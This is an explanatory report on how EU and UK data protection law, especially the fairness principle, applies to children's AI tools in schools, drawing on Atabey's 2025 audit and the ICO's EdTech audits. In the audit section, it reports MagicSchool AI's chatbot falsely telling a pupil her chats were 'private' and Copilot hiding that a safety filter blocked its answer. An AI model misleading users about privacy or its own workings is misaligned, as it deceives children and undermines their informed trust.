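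The law in the two jurisdictions has since diverged. In the EU, the Court of Justice widened Article 22 in *SCHUFA* in December 2023 by holding that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if lenders draw strongly on it. By analogy, a company's reading score might also count as a decision if teachers routinely follow it. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting the article as a list of cases in which automated decisions are allowed. The AI Act also provides for a right to an explanation of significant decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including those used for grading pupils and deciding admissions.

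In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D. Controllers can now make significant decisions without meaningful human involvement on most lawful bases, as long as they inform the person and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. Decisions that use special category data remain more tightly restricted. Emotions inferred from a face are generally not special category data, so decisions based on them would usually come under the looser rules. Because the UK has also not banned emotional AI in schools, protection there depends more on the fairness principle.

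Fairness is a poor substitute for Article 22 and its British replacement in one respect, because it gives a pupil no procedure. Those provisions set out what she can ask for, while under Article 5(1)(a) she has to argue that the result was unfair. Livingstone and colleagues wanted people to be able to correct the data that go into an AI system and contest its decisions, with redress that children can easily use. Being able to correct the data is especially useful in a school, where a wrong entry about a pupil's reading level can affect many later decisions that are each too small to count as significant.

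## What do studies with children and audits of AI tools show?

Whether a school's chatbot treats pupils fairly depends partly on what pupils reasonably expect and partly on what the chatbot does with their data. Atabey has researched both questions, and the ICO has separately audited EdTech companies.

### What children expect

In their 2025 audit, Atabey and colleagues summarise a study in which children expected companies to handle their data fairly and wanted them to be accountable. The children wanted AI in education to benefit society, keep children safe online and support those with additional learning needs, and they trusted their schools to choose the tools. The study appears to be the cross-cultural one that Atabey and three other researchers presented at CHI the same year.

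This trust is legally relevant because the ICO's test is about what people reasonably expect a company to do. A pupil who assumes that her school has vetted a homework chatbot will not expect it to pass information to advertisers, even if a privacy notice mentions this. The children's wish for AI to help those who need it fits Atabey's view that fair processing should benefit the child, but it is less useful as legal evidence because children may want more from companies than they expect to get.

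The Scottish Government's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in school education*, which assesses how new guidance for schools would affect children's rights, summarises several other studies with British pupils that produced more specific answers. In one, 87 children aged 7 to 11 were uncomfortable with extensive data collection and wanted control over consent, particularly before anyone shared their data with outsiders. In another, 22 young people aged 13 to 18 wanted to be able to opt out of AI without being disadvantaged in their education. What the younger children wanted is close to what data protection law already requires, at least where a company relies on consent. The older group asked for more than the law gives pupils whose school relies on its public task.

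*Towards child-centred AI in children's learning futures*, which Atabey co-wrote, reports exploratory workshops with 14 children aged 3 to 10 and their families. Because children as young as 3 took part, it is harder for a company to claim that its users are too young to consult.

But what children expect depends on what they know and what they are used to. In March 2025, Atabey and her co-authors held a workshop for the audit with people aged 14 to 21. Asked about AI in education, participants first thought of searching for information, doing homework and being accused of cheating. They found it hard to recognise that AI was becoming part of their education in ways they could not see. For now this supports the argument that hidden processing is unfair, because people do not expect processing they do not know about. But children who grow up with constant tracking may come to expect it, and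 a survey of their expectations would then make it look fair. Regulators therefore cannot rely on surveys alone and also have to decide which expectations are reasonable.

### How the 2025 audit worked

Atabey, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone chose five generative AI tools that British children already used for learning. Character.AI lets users talk to chatbots that play real or fictional people. Children use it for creative writing, language practice and emotional support, although it was not designed for schools. Grammarly corrects and rewrites text, and also sells a detector for AI-written work. MagicSchool AI offers more than 80 tools for teachers and more than 50 for pupils. Microsoft Copilot is built into the Microsoft 365 software that many schools use. Mind's Eye, made by the British company Smartbox, turns words into pictures for people with disabilities, who can control it with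 their eyes.

The researchers consulted 16 experts, including teachers, privacy engineers, data protection lawyers and an investor, partly to check that the selection matched what schools used. They read the companies' marketing claims, terms and privacy policies. Then they created accounts as children of various ages and used the products while running Ghostery, a tool that identifies trackers on a web page and the companies behind them. They assessed the tools in December 2024 and February 2025 and repeated the checks in August 2025.

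A walkthrough can reveal that a company is doing something its policy rules out, but the researcher sees only what reaches the screen or the browser and has to guess what happens on the company's servers.

### What the researchers found

The clearest example of unfairness came from MagicSchool AI. In February 2025, its support chatbot told the user of a pupil account that their conversations were "private", although the company's policies let schools read them. A child who believed this might tell the chatbot things she would not tell a teacher. The company created a false expectation of privacy and then processed the data in a way that violated it, which would be unfair even under a narrow reading of the principle.

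The researchers also joined MagicSchool AI as a 12-year-old, using a link like one a teacher sends out with homework. The service offered them no privacy policy or settings before they joined. Advertising and analytics cookies were on by default, and the researchers observed trackers including Amazon, Intercom and Google Ads. The consent screen highlighted "Accept all" in purple. It resembles the TikTok pop-ups that the EDPB found unfair, but here a teacher had told the pupil to use the service.

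Atabey and colleagues also report, on weaker evidence, that advertisers from erotic and "friend finder" websites tracked the child. They found these sites by clicking on Intercom in Ghostery and following its connections, which shows a link between Intercom and the adult sites but does not establish that the sites received any information about the child. LSE's press release, *Classroom AI apps expose children to porn site trackers* (2025), made this sensational finding its headline. Its opening sentence also names Grammarly and Character.AI as examples, but the audit's evidence of adult-site tracking comes only from MagicSchool AI.

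Copilot activated commercial trackers, including Google Ads, when a child user visited its website. Microsoft still restricted Copilot to adults when the researchers observed this. In May 2025, the company announced that it would open Copilot to users from the age of 13, which made it harder to defend the tracking on the grounds that no child should have been there. According to Atabey and colleagues, Microsoft announced this without publishing an assessment of the effect on children's rights.

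They also cite an assessment of Copilot by SURF, the IT cooperative of Dutch education and research institutions. When a safety filter blocks a response, Copilot typically replies that it can't answer, without mentioning the filter. SURF considered this unfair under Article 5(1)(a). Its assessment did not cover children, because Microsoft did not offer them the paid service, but like Atabey and her co-authors, SURF applied the fairness principle to a chatbot's behaviour.

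The researchers disabled optional tracking and all generative AI features on a student Grammarly account, then opened ChatGPT in the same browser. A pop-up advertised Grammarly, with "Learn more" in green and "Not now" on a white background. A pupil who had switched off tracking would reasonably expect Grammarly not to use her visit to another site to advertise to her. The pop-up alone does not prove that Grammarly sent browsing data anywhere, since Grammarly has to run on other websites to correct writing there.

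Grammarly also treated accounts opened in the UK and the EU differently from those opened elsewhere. If a child registered in Türkiye and then moved to the UK, the company would by default keep using her data for training and service improvement. She would have less protection than a classmate who had registered in the UK, unless she found the setting and changed it herself.

Some findings concern safety more than data protection. When the researchers posed as a British child with suicidal thoughts, MagicSchool AI's chatbot gave American helpline numbers, and in later exchanges it gave British ones only after the "child" corrected it. Grammarly's chatbot gave suitable British numbers and advised the child to talk to a trusted adult. This difference matters to anyone choosing school software, but giving a child the wrong country's number is not obviously unfair processing of personal data.

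The audit also found some benefits. In an earlier Scottish study, young people aged 13 to 17 with complex needs said Mind's Eye let them express their interests and play with ideas of who they are. It also frustrated some users. One child looking for "kick" was repeatedly offered only "kill" or "kiss". For most of the tools, Atabey and colleagues found little independent evidence on whether children learned more. This lack of evidence is a problem for a company under the positive interpretation of fairness.

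### From observations to ratings

An appendix to the audit rates each tool against the 15 standards of the AADC. Of the 75 ratings, 50 are non-compliant, 21 are mixed or unclear, and 4 are compliant.

| Tool | Non-compliant | Mixed or unclear | Compliant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character.AI | 10 | 4 | 1 |
| Grammarly | 11 | 3 | 1 |
| MagicSchool AI | 11 | 4 | 0 |
| Microsoft Copilot | 7 | 7 | 1 |
| Mind's Eye | 11 | 3 | 1 |

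All five tools failed on default settings, transparency, data minimisation and tools for exercising data protection rights. The walkthroughs reasonably support several of these ratings, because a researcher with a child's account can see whether tracking is on by default or whether there is a complaints button.

Other ratings are hard to justify. Mind's Eye runs only as an app, so the researchers could not use Ghostery on it, and they acknowledged that they did not know what data other apps or services on the child's device processed. They still rated it non-compliant on geolocation, profiling and data minimisation. All five tools also failed the standard on connected toys and devices, although all five are software.

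Atabey, Ringmar Sylwander and Livingstone have since revised some of these judgments. Their 2026 table in MediaLaws, which they label as work in progress, has a separate "insufficient information" category for cases with too little public information to assess. At least 11 of the 50 non-compliant ratings from 2025 moved to this category: geolocation for all five tools, connected toys and devices for four, default settings for one, and data sharing for at least one.

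The change makes the audit more credible, but it also means that the figure of 50 is not a reliable count of legal violations. The 2025 table put missing information and mixed evidence in a single category. The claim that companies largely excluded children from the design of their products has a similar problem. According to the audit's own table of children's rights, there was not enough evidence to judge whether the company behind any of the five tools had respected children's views. A company may have consulted children without publishing the results, and the GDPR does not require it to publish them.

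It is also unclear whether the AADC applied. According to the ICO's *The Children's code and education technologies (edtech)*, a service may fall outside the AADC if it acts as an extension of the school and uses children's data solely for the school's educational purposes. A provider that also uses the data for something else, such as product development, may be covered. The finding on advertising cookies is therefore both evidence of unfairness by MagicSchool AI and a reason to apply the AADC to it. A researcher would need to see the contract before rating a tool used strictly on a school's instructions. The ratings are the researchers' own legal opinions, which no court or regulator has confirmed.

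The 5Rights Foundation, which campaigns for stricter rules on children's technology, paid for the audit. Its staff helped run the workshop, and the participants came from its network of youth ambassadors. LSE published the press release days before the House of Lords was due to debate amendments on EdTech, some of them in the name of Baroness Kidron, the foundation's honorary president. The release quotes Atabey and a 5Rights official but none of the five companies. All this is a reason for caution about the choice of tools, the doubtful ratings and the headline about pornography, where the researchers had more room for judgment, but it doesn't make a screenshot of a consent screen less reliable. The audit covered only five tools, chosen partly because some evidence about them was available, so it cannot show how common these practices are across EdTech. Atabey and colleagues call their results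 indicative.

### The regulator's own audits

During 2024 and 2025, the ICO audited 28 EdTech providers whose products British schools use widely. It published the results in *Edtech examined* on 24 June 2026. The products included classroom apps, learning systems, safeguarding tools and databases of pupils' records.

According to Schools Week's *Ed tech companies used pupil data without telling schools*, nearly three quarters of the providers could not show that their additional uses of children's data, which included developing products and analysing performance, were fair. Some providers trained AI functions on the data, and one sold anonymised profiles for education research. Many providers had not mentioned the additional uses in their contracts with schools.

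This is better evidence than Atabey's audit on how common the problem is, and it comes from the body that enforces the law. It also supports her view that fairness requires a company to do something specific, since the ICO expected providers to be able to explain why a use was fair. Still, the companies that failed to show this were not necessarily using data unfairly, since some may have had good reasons that they never wrote down.

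Government Technology's *ICO warns edtech providers over data protection* adds that the audits were voluntary and that the ICO received no evidence of harm to children. The audits covered 28 of up to 1,200 EdTech businesses in England. A company that expects to do badly has a reason not to volunteer, so the sector as a whole may be worse than the companies audited. The ICO still expected those companies to justify their uses of the data, so the absence of known harm is not a complete defence.

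The ICO made 596 recommendations, and providers accepted 98% of them. The trade body for educational suppliers pointed to substantial evidence of good practice, and DIGIT, a technology news site, reports that the ICO recorded 118 examples. Jen Persson of the campaign group Defend Digital Me objected that the ICO had not named the products, so schools cannot tell which ones broke the law. People outside the ICO also cannot tell whether the products included Atabey's five tools. A head teacher can learn from Atabey what a named product looked like from a pupil's account in 2025, and from the ICO what tends to go wrong inside companies, but she cannot learn from either whether the software she is about to buy is fair.

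The ICO's results will also need updating. The law firm Burges Salmon notes that the audits took place before the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 came into force, so they do not reflect its changes, including the new clause on children in Article 25.

### Uptake by governments

The Scottish Government used the 2025 audit as one of four existing studies in its impact assessment on AI in schools, which officials signed off in January 2026. It repeated the audit's concerns about opaque data practices and commercial exploitation, and concluded that they reinforce the need for guidance. 5Rights Foundation's *Better EdTech Futures* describes this as using the research "to shape its approach".

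The audit's influence on the guidance is harder to trace. The government had begun work on the guidance in June 2025, two months before the audit appeared. The government removed references to chatbots, but it attributes that change to the Children and Young People's Commissioner Scotland and to emerging evidence of problems with chatbots. It also added that if a child objects to using AI, schools must listen to the child's views and then deal with them under their own policies, which falls well short of a right to refuse. The guidance is not statutory, and local authorities can make their own decisions.

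The Scottish Government also uses "fairness" in a different sense from Atabey. Its principle of "equity and fairness" mainly means giving pupils equal access to technology and respecting their diversity, while compliance with data protection law is a separate requirement. The assessment uses the audit's evidence but not its theory of fairness. It also states that no evidence gaps prevent it from determining the guidance's impact, although Atabey and colleagues had stressed how little anyone knows about what these tools do for children's learning.

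In England, the government has moved towards checking products before schools buy them. Tes' *DfE sets out edtech safety standards* (2026) reports November proposals covering AI tutoring tools, software for pupils with special educational needs and schools' information systems. According to Lucas's *Ed tech certification scheme* (2026), the Department for Education will run a certification scheme itself, and ministers may make participation compulsory if too few companies join. The audit had recommended that public authorities publish and regularly update a list of approved EdTech tools, which a certification scheme could provide. Others had long asked for something similar, so the scheme doesn't show that the audit persuaded the government.

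The ICO is also preparing a statutory code on children's personal data in digital education systems, which will draw on its 28 audits. When the ICO published the audits, the government intended to require the code through secondary legislation but had not yet done so. Digital Watch's *Data Protection Act regulations bring AI code requirement into force* reports that regulations requiring the ICO to prepare a separate code on AI and automated decisions took effect on 12 May 2026.

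Atabey and her co-authors want the EdTech code to refer explicitly to children's rights. The ICO's draft strategy for 2026 to 2028 offers them some encouragement, since the first of its four priorities is "Personal data use that helps, not harms, children" (Archibald, 2026, *The ICO sets its plans for next two years*). If the ICO includes the word "helps" in the code, EdTech companies will have to show how pupils benefit from the use of their data, and the audits suggest that few could do so now.
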